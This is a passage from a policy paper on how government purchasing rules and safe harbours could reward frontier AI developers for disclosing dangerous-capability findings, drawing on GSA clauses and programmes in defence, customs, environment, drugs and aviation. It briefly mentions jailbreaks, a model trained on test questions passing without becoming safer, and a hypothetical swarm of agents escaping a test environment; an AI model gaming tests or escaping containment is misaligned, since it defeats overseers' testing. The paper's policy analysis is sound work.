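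A test of the deployed product mostly measures whether its safeguards hold, whereas CAISI often tests versions with reduced safeguards. The purchasing test would reveal a chatbot that readily gives dangerous answers, but it could miss an ability that a new jailbreak would expose. It is still useful because a developer can't avoid it by staying out of a safety programme. Meta, which CAISI has not announced as a partner, would have to accept the test on any covered GSA contract.

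The government can suspend use of the model if it dislikes what it finds. This term may add little in practice, since buyers of ordinary software can also stop using it whenever they like. The term still affects disclosure because the supplier sends its reports to the contracting officer, who manages the contract and can act against the supplier under it. The clause does not require reports to CAISI, which could judge whether a reported weakness is serious.

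The clause also prohibits a supplier from using government data to train or improve its models for other customers, unless the contract expressly allows it. Agencies have good reason to insist on this, since a model can memorise confidential documents, but it can hinder safety work. If a federal employee finds a new jailbreak, the supplier cannot use that conversation to train a filter for all its customers without permission. It could probably write its own examples of the jailbreak, although the line between learning from a conversation and using it isn't clear. The March draft also counted the government's test questions as government data, so a supplier could not have trained on those either. That was sensible, because a model trained on the questions would pass the test without becoming safer.

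### Does any provision reward a supplier for sharing?

Three provisions offer a supplier something in connection with disclosure, but none rewards it for sharing dangerous-capability results.

The first applies to models whose developers publish nearly everything. A contractor doesn't have to pass down the requirements on foreign ownership and control for a "fully open model", one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are available for inspection. Open-weight models, for which only the parameters are published, get no such exemption. The exemption rewards transparency with lighter duties, but no frontier developer is likely to publish its training data to get it. It also doesn't depend on test results, so a fully open model would qualify even if its developer had never tested it for dangerous abilities.

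The second reduces paperwork by letting suppliers with FedRAMP approval meet the clause's notice duty with the incident reports they already send to FedRAMP or CISA. The reports must contain substantially the same information and go to the contracting officer at the same time. Mondaq (2026) calls this a safe harbour. It protects suppliers from having to report the same incident twice, but it doesn't stop the government from using the report against them. In the participation condition, it lowers *C*, the direct cost, but doesn't change the expected loss from disclosure.

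The third provision is in GSA's general rules on changing contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memorandum by GSA's senior procurement official, lets contracting officers add new terms to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", meaning that each side gives something of value. In principle, an officer could pay a supplier to accept the reporting duties early. But GSA changes the terms of Multiple Award Schedule contracts in bulk, and a supplier that wants to stay in the catalogue has little room to bargain.

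With so little on offer, a supplier's decision to report depends mostly on the penalty for silence. Consider a supplier with a one-year order worth $10 million, paid evenly as the agency uses the model, that discovers it has materially violated the clause. All the probabilities here are guesses:

- reporting brings a 20% chance of a 30-day suspension, which would cost about $0.83 million in revenue;
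- it brings a 2% chance of termination for cause, which would cost the whole order and, at most, another $2.5 million, because the clause caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

The expected loss from reporting is 0.20 × $0.83 million + 0.02 × $12.5 million, or about $0.42 million. Suppose the government would cut off all of the supplier's federal work, worth $50 million, if it discovered that the supplier had hidden the violation. Staying silent would cost more on average than reporting if the chance of discovery is above 0.42 ÷ 50, or about 0.8%. The supplier's own employees and subcontractors might report the violation, so it would be foolish to rely on secrecy.

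The threat of losing all federal work is realistic. According to Koses, GSA staff must refer serious contract improprieties and performance deficiencies to an official who can debar a company from federal contracts. A company that knowingly conceals a breach while billing the government also risks triple damages under the False Claims Act.

The result is different if the supplier discovers a dangerous capability that the clause doesn't cover, because staying silent then doesn't breach the clause. If telling the contracting officer carries the same 20% chance of a 30-day suspension, the supplier expects to lose about $0.17 million by reporting and gains nothing. That amount is tiny for a frontier developer, and some would report anyway out of responsibility or to protect their reputation. But the rule still discourages a disclosure that only the developer can make.

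Repeated reporting might also harm a supplier's record. Deficiencies that continue over time or affect several contracts may warrant debarment, so a company that carefully reports every problem could have a worse record than a careless one. Under Koses's memorandum, contracting officers should avoid repeatedly declaring a company unfit because of the same past performance, and a company facing debarment gets 30 days to respond and can ask to see the record. The term that lets the government suspend a supplier's model "at any time" does not include comparable protection.

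### The budget office's memoranda and CAISI

GSA's clause follows policy from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issued two memoranda in April 2025 on how agencies should use and buy AI. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives benefits, and to assess its likely effects before they use it. In M-25-22, which covers purchasing, OMB asks agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, to favour American AI and to prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

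M-25-21 creates some demand for disclosure because an agency needs information from the developer to assess a high-impact system. GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to provide that information on request, along with system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and limitations. But the draft covered only "existing" commercial documentation, so a developer with a 200-page system card would have had to hand over far more material for critics to find fault with than a developer with a two-page one.

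A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements Trump's order against what he called "woke AI". It tells agencies to obtain basic documents when they buy an LLM, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. This comes closest to an entry condition for frontier models, but the memorandum sets no minimum standard for testing dangerous capabilities and discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish such cards for their main models, so the requirement probably changes little for them. It may matter more for smaller suppliers that have published nothing.

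CAISI could connect purchasing with safety testing, since it signed an agreement with GSA in 2026 to collaborate on evaluation. The agreement places no duty on developers, and its value as an incentive depends on what CAISI tells buyers. If CAISI gave buyers the results of its voluntary pre-release tests, developers with good results might win more sales, but those expecting bad results would have the strongest reason not to take part. If CAISI kept the results from buyers, a developer could share its worst findings without losing sales, but it wouldn't gain any either.

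CAISI could also help buyers without changing its voluntary programme. GSA has a contractual right to test deployed models for safety, but most contracting officers don't know how to write a test for cyber or biological risks, which CAISI knows how to do. Developers outside the programme would face the same test as members, so joining would add no burden in the purchasing process.

### Self-reports in local government

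Cities and counties have less bargaining power than federal agencies and usually lack a laboratory, so they rely on what suppliers tell them. San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, which now provides shared templates to local governments across the United States. Its AI FactSheet is a form for suppliers to describe a system's training data, performance, known biases and the conditions under which it works badly.

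A form like this works as an entry condition if a city refuses to buy without one, but the buyer usually can't check the answers. Suppose two companies sell software that reads licence plates. One writes that its error rate triples in heavy rain, and the other writes that performance "may vary". A careful purchasing officer would trust the first company more, but an officer with 30 forms to read may see only a product with a problem. Unless the city tests both systems or penalises vague answers, the more honest supplier runs the greater risk of losing the sale. Frontier developers also have reason to say little because their answers may become public through a records request.

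### Britain and the European Union

British guidance since 2024 has given public buyers sample questions about suppliers' use of AI. The questions cover whether a company used AI to write its bid and whether AI forms part of the service. They don't cover the results of dangerous-capability tests, which would be of little relevance to most of the products a council or hospital buys.

Procurement law limits how European buyers could award points for such results. EU law requires the criteria for comparing bids to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, and it rules out criteria about a company's general policies. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 has a similar rule. A ministry buying a chatbot could therefore give points for safety tests of that chatbot, but it would struggle to justify points for a developer's practice of reporting incidents involving its unreleased models, even though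 those reports might be more valuable to the public.

A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission has also published model contract terms for AI, updated in March 2025. Under the version for high-risk systems, the supplier must maintain a risk management system, provide technical documentation and keep records. These are contractual duties, like those in GSA's clause, and buyers may choose whether to use the model terms.

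The EU has less need to use purchasing to get information from frontier developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for severe risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, whether or not any government buys the model. A European buyer that offered points for the same reports when scoring bids would be rewarding developers for something the law already requires. It would learn more by offering points for information the law doesn't cover, such as reports of near misses.

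## What happened when other industries were offered benefits for joining voluntary programmes?

American agencies have rewarded companies and their staff for joining voluntary programmes since the 1970s. The closest parallel to an AI safety programme is in defence, where the Pentagon wanted contractors to report break-ins they would rather have kept quiet.

### Threat information for defence contractors

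The Department of Defense (2012) set out rules for a voluntary programme it had been piloting for several years. Contractors that joined told the department about attacks on their networks. In return, they received government information about attackers' methods, some of it classified, which they could use to look for intruders in their systems.

Few companies joined. Peck Law, a law firm, put participation at about 1,000 contractors when the rules changed in March 2024. Until then, a company needed a security clearance, an approved digital certificate and a signed agreement with the Pentagon, and 45% of the 266 companies that applied in 2022 did not qualify. Roughly 10,000 companies hold such clearances, so perhaps one in ten joined. The others may not have valued the information enough, or may have lacked the staff to use it. The Department of Defense (2024) has now opened the programme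 to every contractor whose unclassified systems handle protected defence information.

These figures only measure participation. To learn whether members suffered fewer successful attacks, the Pentagon would have to compare them with similar contractors outside the programme.

The Pentagon soon made some reporting compulsory. From 2013, a contract clause required suppliers to report cyber incidents affecting certain defence information within 72 hours. The voluntary programme continued alongside it to encourage "greater threat information sharing" than the contracts demand, according to the 2024 rule quoted in *Pentagon issues final rule to expand defense industrial base cyber program eligibility* (Friedman, 2024). One Pentagon centre receives both the compulsory and the voluntary reports.

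The clause also required security controls, and the Pentagon at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked multifactor login and protected sensitive files poorly. The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which many contractors would need an outside assessor's approval to win work.

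That requirement was due to take effect on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reported that officials blamed the cost, which they said was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the government will check a selection. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* adds that contracting officers must remove outside certification from existing contracts, but contractors must still report incidents. Reporting proved easier to sustain than independent checking, probably because companies pay for an assessment every few years but only pay for reporting when something goes wrong.

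### Fewer inspections for trusted traders

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism in November 2001. Importers, hauliers and other traders agree to meet security standards and let officials check their supply chains. In return, CBP offers them fewer cargo inspections, faster lanes at the border and an assigned contact at the agency. The programme had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, and members handled more than half of American imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

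The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, has examined the scheme several times. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) found that CBP was granting benefits before verifying members' security. Officials checked applicants' customs records and intelligence on them, but relied on the applicants' own descriptions of their security.

CBP had advertised that shipments from its highest tier of members were nine times less likely to face a security examination than non-members' shipments. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) compared the two groups' shipments by air, road, sea and rail from 2011 to 2015. In the data, members did not consistently get fewer examinations or faster processing. This surprised the programme's managers, who then found errors in the data, and GAO concluded that nobody could tell how much members had benefited. CBP finished correcting the records in 2019.

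Even if the "nine times" figure were accurate, a trader could not work out from it alone what membership was worth. Suppose customs examines 4.5% of non-members' shipments and 0.5% of members', and each examination costs $1,000 in fees and delay. An importer with 1,000 shipments a year would avoid 40 examinations and save $40,000. One with 20 shipments would save $800, which is unlikely to cover the cost of meeting the standards.

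The latest audit, GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), found that 480 members were involved in about 2,200 security incidents, such as drug smuggling, between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years. Members carry half the trade and were involved in about 1% of all incidents, but the two shares aren't comparable because four-fifths of all incidents involved express parcel carriers. Also, if members really do get fewer inspections, officials will find less contraband in their cargo even when it contains just as much.

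CBP's guidance told staff to investigate every incident involving a member, but they fully investigated only 35, fewer than 2% of the total. CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members involved. It took no action against one air carrier after a drug seizure in September 2021, and the carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it two years later. CBP reinstated the carrier in April 2024, and it was involved in another 76 incidents by the end of September.

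Members can also report incidents themselves, but the programme's acting director told GAO that they rarely do. When they did, field offices recorded the reports as written notes and headquarters left them out of its incident log, so the programme did not analyse them for patterns.

### Recognition and lighter oversight for polluters

Environmental programmes provide the best statistical evidence, because the government publishes each plant's toxic emissions whether or not its owner joins. Researchers still have to account for selection. A company already cutting pollution loses little by joining, so members can look cleaner than non-members even if the programme achieves nothing.

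In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It offered public recognition and some technical advice, and about 1,300 companies joined. Total releases halved a year ahead of schedule. However, the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, so it counted reductions companies had made before the programme began.

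In 1999, Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon modelled which chemical companies chose to join and estimated that membership had reduced releases. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later weighted each chemical by its toxicity and excluded two that the law was already phasing out. She found no reduction among chemical plants, although members in some other industries did improve. In 2007, Khanna and Martina Vidovic concluded that members' cuts mostly continued a trend that had begun before the programme. Whether membership appears to have worked can therefore depend on what the researcher assumes members would have done otherwise.

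A second programme, the EPA's Performance Track, gave members with good records fewer routine inspections from 2000. In 2007 the agency's inspector general checked a sample of 30 members and found that only two had met all their improvement commitments. The EPA closed the programme in 2009.

The EPA's offer to companies that report their own violations has worked better. Since 1995 the agency has waived most or all of the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation itself, reports it promptly and fixes it. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short compared plants that reported violations with similar plants that did not. The reporting plants later complied better and had fewer accidental releases, and regulators inspected them less often. The researchers could match plants only on observed characteristics, so better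 management could still explain part of the difference.

Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to report if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, since a company that doesn't expect to be caught has little to gain from leniency.

### Priority review vouchers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rewards companies that develop drugs for certain diseases with a voucher for a faster decision on another drug. Congress created the scheme in 2007 for neglected tropical diseases, and later added rare childhood diseases and threats such as smallpox. The voucher cuts the FDA's target time for a decision from ten months to six. Companies can sell their vouchers, and the sale prices indicate how much a voucher is worth.

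| Year | Seller | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | BioMarin | $67.5 million |
| 2015 | United Therapeutics | $350 million |
| 2017 | Sarepta | $125 million |
| 2018 | Ultragenyx | $81 million |
| 2025 | Bavarian Nordic | $160 million |

Sanofi and Regeneron bought BioMarin's voucher and used it to get a cholesterol drug approved about a month before a rival's. That helped show other companies how useful a voucher could be, and prices rose. Prices then fell as the FDA issued more vouchers, and for several years most sold for around $100 million.

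Vouchers sell for less when more are available, because the companies with the most to gain buy first. Suppose five companies value faster review next year at $350 million, $240 million, $150 million, $100 million and $70 million. A single voucher could sell for up to $350 million. If four are for sale, the last can sell for no more than $100 million, and owners of the others will struggle to charge much more. When Congress let the childhood-disease scheme lapse at the end of 2024, buyers expected fewer new vouchers, and prices rose to $150 million and above in 2025.

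It is less clear that vouchers produced new medicines. In 2020, Congress's auditors found few studies of the question, and those studies reported little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies the auditors interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but companies that might receive a voucher have reason to say so. Thomas Hwang and colleagues found in 2019 that the childhood-disease voucher had not increased the number of drugs entering trials, though more of those already in trials moved to the second phase.

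Some priority review vouchers rewarded work that was already finished. Novartis received the first one in 2009 for a malaria drug it had sold in other countries for years. Computing credits for developers that already let CAISI test their models would repeat this mistake.

### Protection for pilots who report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

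The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. It soon handed the system to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report. NASA removes anything that identifies the reporter before it shares a report, except when the report concerns an accident or a crime.

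The reward is protection from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot:

- reported to NASA within ten days;
- broke the rule by accident;
- has had no other violation in the past five years.

People have filed more than two million reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA uses them to warn about confusing charts, faulty equipment and badly designed procedures. It also cautions that the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common the problem is, since people choose what to report. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting.

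The evidence that protection matters is stronger. Many US airlines run their own reporting schemes with the FAA and the pilots' unions. In 2008 the scheme at American Airlines lapsed after the union complained that managers were using reports to discipline pilots. The FAA's promise hadn't changed, but pilots also needed protection from their employer.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) proposes a voluntary, anonymised database for AI at NIST, modelled on NASA's, along with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. NIST would be a less independent host than NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models.

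### RAND's comparison of security regimes

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, compared seven security regimes in other sectors to see what might work for AI. The regimes cover chemical plants, nuclear power, electricity, health records, payment cards, classified contracts and other sensitive defence work. Companies can avoid the two defence regimes by declining the contracts, but they must comply with the other five to stay in those lines of business.

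Mitch and colleagues found that a voluntary programme works only if companies value the benefits it offers enough to pay for compliance. A company that earns little from government work, as Anthropic does, can give up that work unless being excluded from it would also drive away private customers.

Self-assessment also failed outside defence. The US health department relied on it in the early years of its rules on patient records, and when officials began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. Slow FedRAMP approvals also led some federal agencies to use unapproved cloud services.

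Electricity companies began with voluntary standards after a blackout in 1965. Some didn't follow them, and the industry body itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after another huge blackout. By contrast, the chemical plant regime lost its legal authority in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce it. CAISI has no permanent basis in law either, so developers can't be sure that a reward for joining would continue if CAISI closed.

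Mitch and colleagues then rated four ways to improve security at AI developers.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards that the government enforces | High | High | Low |
| Security approval for sales to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
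| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are informed judgements. RAND couldn't establish which regime works best because there is little public data on how secure companies are under each one. It also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers, and it studied how to protect systems and data, which is easier to inspect than whether a company has disclosed everything it knows about a model.

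### What carries over to a market of five

Leading AI developers would be much easier to check because there are few of them. CBP had 157 staff for almost 11,000 members, and American health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations. A government could examine every leading AI developer before granting any benefit, and Mitch and colleagues expect that a small industry would allow more tailored rules. The cost of outside audits helped to halt the Pentagon's certification scheme, but it would matter much less to a company with billions in revenue than to a small defence supplier.

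Faster review could also work as an incentive for AI developers. On the earlier assumptions, each day of delay costs a developer with a $65 billion run rate about $18 million, so finishing testing ten days sooner would be worth $180 million, more than most FDA vouchers have sold for. The FDA's vouchers lose value as more are issued because each new one goes to a less eager buyer. Faster testing might not lose value as more developers joined, because CAISI could test five models at once if it had enough evaluators. With too few evaluators, moving one developer up the queue would push another back. Faster testing also can't attract a developer that would otherwise skip testing, because the delay it shortens is caused by the government's own testing.

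The right to resell a reward would help smaller developers most. A start-up that couldn't use all its computing credits could sell the rest at close to the market price, just as small drug companies sell vouchers to large ones. But the government would lose control over who uses its machines, and a frontier developer could buy public computing time without joining the safety programme.

Anonymity won't protect AI developers as well as it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands who fly similar aircraft. If a report described a swarm of agents escaping a test environment and attacking Hugging Face, every reader would know that it came from OpenAI. A developer would therefore need a legal promise about how officials could use its report. An individual employee would be easier to hide, because the largest developers have thousands. But an engineer who describes a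 failed safety test might reveal trade secrets, which a pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude does not.

Removing a member from a programme is harder when the government depends on that member. US Customs and Border Protection can suspend one importer without disrupting trade, and it still hesitated to act against a repeat offender. An agency that depends on one of five AI developers has more reason to hesitate. Even after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, other officials discussed using its newest model.

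Public recognition, the main reward in the 1991 toxics programme, offers little to companies that are already famous. It might matter more to a developer trying to catch up and win the trust of cautious customers.

Economists evaluated the EPA's programme using data on thousands of plants, inside and outside the programme, from before and after it began. Researchers won't be able to do the same for an AI programme with five developers that release different models at different times. They will have to compare each company with its own past. Most of what a safety programme asks for is confidential, so that comparison will be impossible unless officials, before offering a reward, record what each developer already shares.

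## Under what conditions would procurement reward information sharing?

A government buyer may not have to reward disclosure, according to a classic argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made in separate papers in 1981. If sellers can prove how good their products are at little cost, and buyers treat silence as bad news, every seller ends up revealing what it knows.

Suppose five AI developers bid for a contract and each has tested its own safeguards, with results of 1 (worst), 2, 3, 4 and 5. If all five stayed silent, the buyer would assume that each had the average result, 3. The developers with a 4 or a 5 would therefore do better by showing their results. The buyer would then assume an average of 2 for the remaining three, so the developer with a 3 would show its result too. The assumed average for the last two would be 1.5, so the developer with a 2 would also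 disclose. Only the developer with a 1 would stay silent, and the buyer could infer its result. Economists call this unravelling.

### Why suppliers stay silent anyway

Unravelling depends on buyers being suspicious of silence, but people are often too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the argument on 324 people. One player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. About 95% of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 earned them more because the guessers overestimated hidden numbers.

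Over 45 rounds, players reached the predicted result only when they switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round. A contracting officer gets much less feedback and may never learn what the bidders for a large AI contract left out.

Disclosure also has a cost, which for a developer is mostly the reaction of regulators, customers and competitors. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, describe the value *P* that a market puts on a silent company as

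*P* = the average of *x* among companies with *x* < *P* + *c*

where *x* is a company's true value and *c* is its cost of disclosing. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10, *P* works out at 10, and every company worth less than 20 stays silent. At a cost of 25, every company worth less than 50 does. Bertomeu and colleagues add that a cost doesn't always lead to silence. If very bad outcomes are common enough, the market marks silence down so heavily that companies pay the cost and disclose. An agency buying a model for a weapons laboratory might be that suspicious, but a city buying a chatbot probably isn't.

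Silence can also mean that a supplier has nothing to reveal. Suppose, in the same example, that disclosure has no cost and one company in five never ran the test. Companies that scored below about 31 can stay silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from companies that never ran it. If half never ran it, the cut-off rises to about 41. Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI developer has run, so this problem is probably common.

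A developer can also avoid having anything to disclose by not investigating its risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that compulsory disclosure makes firms reveal more of what they already know, but that firms gather more information when they can keep unfavourable findings private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises a similar concern, that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. A buyer can partly avoid this problem by requiring developers to run tests or by running the tests itself.

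Finally, the argument assumes that the buyer can check what a supplier reveals. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points out that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and choose what goes into a model card. Even if every number on the card is true, the buyer doesn't know how many unfavourable results the supplier left out.

Companies can also avoid sharing useful information by disclosing risks only vaguely. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared companies' filings with a record of 1,901 AI incidents. The share of companies whose filings disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Their disclosures matched the risks that people attribute to AI in general more closely than they matched the companies' own incidents. A buyer that gave points for any statement about risk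 would get much the same warning from every bidder, so it should give points only for specific findings about a specific model.

### A $200 million bid

For example, a developer bidding for a $200 million contract might find a flaw in its model. At a 30% margin, the contract would bring $60 million in profit. If the developer's chance of winning is 50% when it says nothing and 30% when it reports the flaw, reporting would reduce its expected profit by 0.20 × $60 million, or $12 million.

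The buyer can outweigh that loss by penalising concealment. If officials would discover one in ten hidden flaws, the penalty must exceed $120 million, twice the profit on the whole contract.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty that equals the $12 million loss |
|---|---|
| 5% | $240 million |
| 10% | $120 million |
| 25% | $48 million |
| 40% | $30 million |

These penalties apply whether or not the developer wins. If only the winner pays, the penalties must be twice as large, because a silent developer wins half the time. The last row matters most in practice because, at a 40% chance of discovery, the buyer needs no fine and can disqualify any developer it catches during the competition. Disqualification takes away a bid worth 0.50 × $60 million, or $30 million, to the silent developer.

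Without a credible penalty, the buyer has to award enough scoring points for the report to restore the 20 percentage points that reporting takes off the developer's chance of winning. A cash bonus would be an expensive substitute. If only the winner received it, it would have to be $40 million to have an expected value of $12 million, because a developer that reports has a 30% chance of winning.

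Giving a developer full credit for reporting a flaw seems to ignore the flaw itself, and a buyer has good reason to avoid a flawed model. The buyer can solve this by scoring the report and the flaw separately. Developers would lose no points for a flaw they have reported and fixed. For a flaw that remains, they would lose points according to how much it reduces the model's usefulness, and they would lose many more for a flaw they hid. The buyer also needs to grade reports by the seriousness of the flaw, or bidders will collect points for reporting trivial ones.

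More generally, reporting pays when

*K* + *f* × *F* ≥ *q* × *M* + *pL*

*K* is the value of the credit, *f* the chance that officials discover a concealed flaw, and *F* the penalty. On the other side, *q* is the fall in the chance of winning, *M* is the profit on the contract, and *pL* is the expected loss from disclosure outside the contract, as in the participation condition. A purchasing rule can change these terms only if it meets several conditions:

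1. The buyer gives credit for reports when it scores bids, which raises *K*.
2. A safe harbour limits what officials may do with a report, which lowers *pL*.
3. A capable tester checks reports and looks for omissions, which raises *f*.
4. The contract is large enough for *K* and *F* to matter to the developer.
5. The buyer can refuse a leading model, or *F* is an empty threat.
6. Findings can lawfully reach safety bodies and rivals, because otherwise only the buyer benefits.
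7. The rules outlast the government that wrote them.

### Credit, protection and checking

GSA's clause does not meet the first condition because it puts the same duties in every contract it covers. An agency could add a scoring criterion for information sharing to a particular competition without waiting for GSA to change the clause.

The safe harbour may be worth more than the points. In the earlier illustration of government action, the added expected loss from joining a safety programme was $50 million, about four times the $12 million in this example. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in an expert workshop suggested that without a safe harbour, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand the risks.

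Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose safe harbours for outside auditors and researchers that would suit suppliers too. These would protect people who test in good faith under published rules and disclose responsibly, though they would have to show that they met the conditions if anyone disputed it. The equivalent for a supplier would be a promise that if it reports a flaw promptly, officials won't use the report to disqualify it or suspend its model while it fixes the flaw. Officials could still act on information from other sources.

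The promise shouldn't cover lawsuits by people the flaw harmed. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. But a promise from the buying agency alone is too narrow. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export rules, and no contracting officer could have prevented that. Only Congress, or the president while in office, can make the promise for every agency that might act.

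Checking reports is easier than finding what a developer left out. CAISI could reproduce a reported jailbreak, but it would have to search for a hidden one. Developers also worry about handing over details of their safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests using the encrypted transfers and secure document systems that auditors already use. But it also argues that while confidential sharing can limit damage to a developer's public reputation, it can't stop a regulator from finding the developer's practices inadequate.

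### Contract size and the power to refuse

A larger contract encourages reporting only if the scoring rule already favours it, because a larger contract also increases the profit from hiding a flaw. If credit for the report raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points and the deduction for the flaw lowers it by 20, the developer's expected gain from reporting is 5% of the contract's profit, or $3 million in the example. To outweigh a *pL* of $50 million, the profit would have to be $1 billion and the contract about $3.3 billion, nearly 17 times the ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier developers. If a safe harbour cut *pL* to $5 million, a contract of about $330 million would be enough.

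The buyer must also be willing to refuse a supplier. In October 2026, federal orders excluded the Chinese developer DeepSeek from government purchases under the same 2018 act that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The order for civilian agencies cited known technical vulnerabilities and DeepSeek's duty to give the Chinese government certain access, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). American agencies had plenty of other suppliers, so the exclusion probably caused them little difficulty.

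Anthropic's exclusion is better evidence, because the Pentagon gave up a model whose capabilities Hegseth had praised. But it did so when other developers were ready to accept its terms. If all the leading developers rejected a reporting condition, an agency would find it much harder to insist on it. Dividing the work among two or three suppliers makes it easier to drop one, but makes each contract smaller, which weakens the reward for reporting.

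### What a buyer may lawfully score

American law lets an agency impose restrictive conditions on a purchase only as far as its needs require or another law allows. A bidder that thinks a condition goes too far can challenge it before bidding closes. An agency could easily justify asking about known flaws in the model it is buying. Asking about an unreleased model is harder to justify, though the agency could argue that the same staff and controls produce both. American agencies also routinely consider a bidder's past performance, which would include prompt reporting of problems on earlier contracts.

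A 1949 law on government purchasing lets the president set terms for all federal contractors if the terms promote economy and efficiency. In 1979 a federal appeals court let President Carter use this power to hold contractors to wage and price guidelines, but in 2022 several courts blocked President Biden's requirement that contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19. A reporting duty tied to the models that agencies use would be easier to defend in court than one that covered everything a developer does.

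The newest federal purchasing rule on information, Executive Order 14438 of 20 November 2026, restricts sharing for now. Trump relied on the same "economy and efficiency" argument for it, as Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) explains. Contractors must tell the White House and the contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch, and must withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A developer that reported a flaw to an agency might therefore have to keep its correspondence from a congressional committee. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* predicts legal challenges over the 1949 law, Congress's subpoena power and contractors' free speech.

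Free speech law might also limit a duty to publish. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't require groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt its policy on prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded work. A developer could cite that case against a duty to publish findings on models the government isn't buying. The argument would be weaker against a duty to report facts confidentially to officials.

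European buyers face a stricter test. Their scoring criteria must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, though the criteria can cover how the supplier made the product. In a 2012 case about a Dutch province's contract for coffee machines and their ingredients, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a buyer could give points for fair-trade ingredients, but not that it could require suppliers to show socially responsible business practices in general. By analogy, a ministry could give points for how a developer dealt with incidents while training the model on offer.

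Britain's Procurement Act 2023 also requires criteria to be clear, measurable, specific and proportionate. A criterion that awards points for reporting serious jailbreaks of the purchased model within 72 hours would be much more likely to meet that test than one that awards them for "a commitment to transparency", which would probably fail.

European law already rewards candour in one situation. A company facing exclusion for misconduct can stay in the competition if it compensates the victims, actively helps investigators establish the facts and changes its practices. A buyer could apply the same reasoning to developers that report their own misconduct before anyone discovers it.

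### Passing findings to rivals

A flaw in one developer's model often affects other developers' models, so the government may want rivals to hear about it. Competition law limits how companies can share this information. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can help companies reach such agreements.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same distinction to AI:

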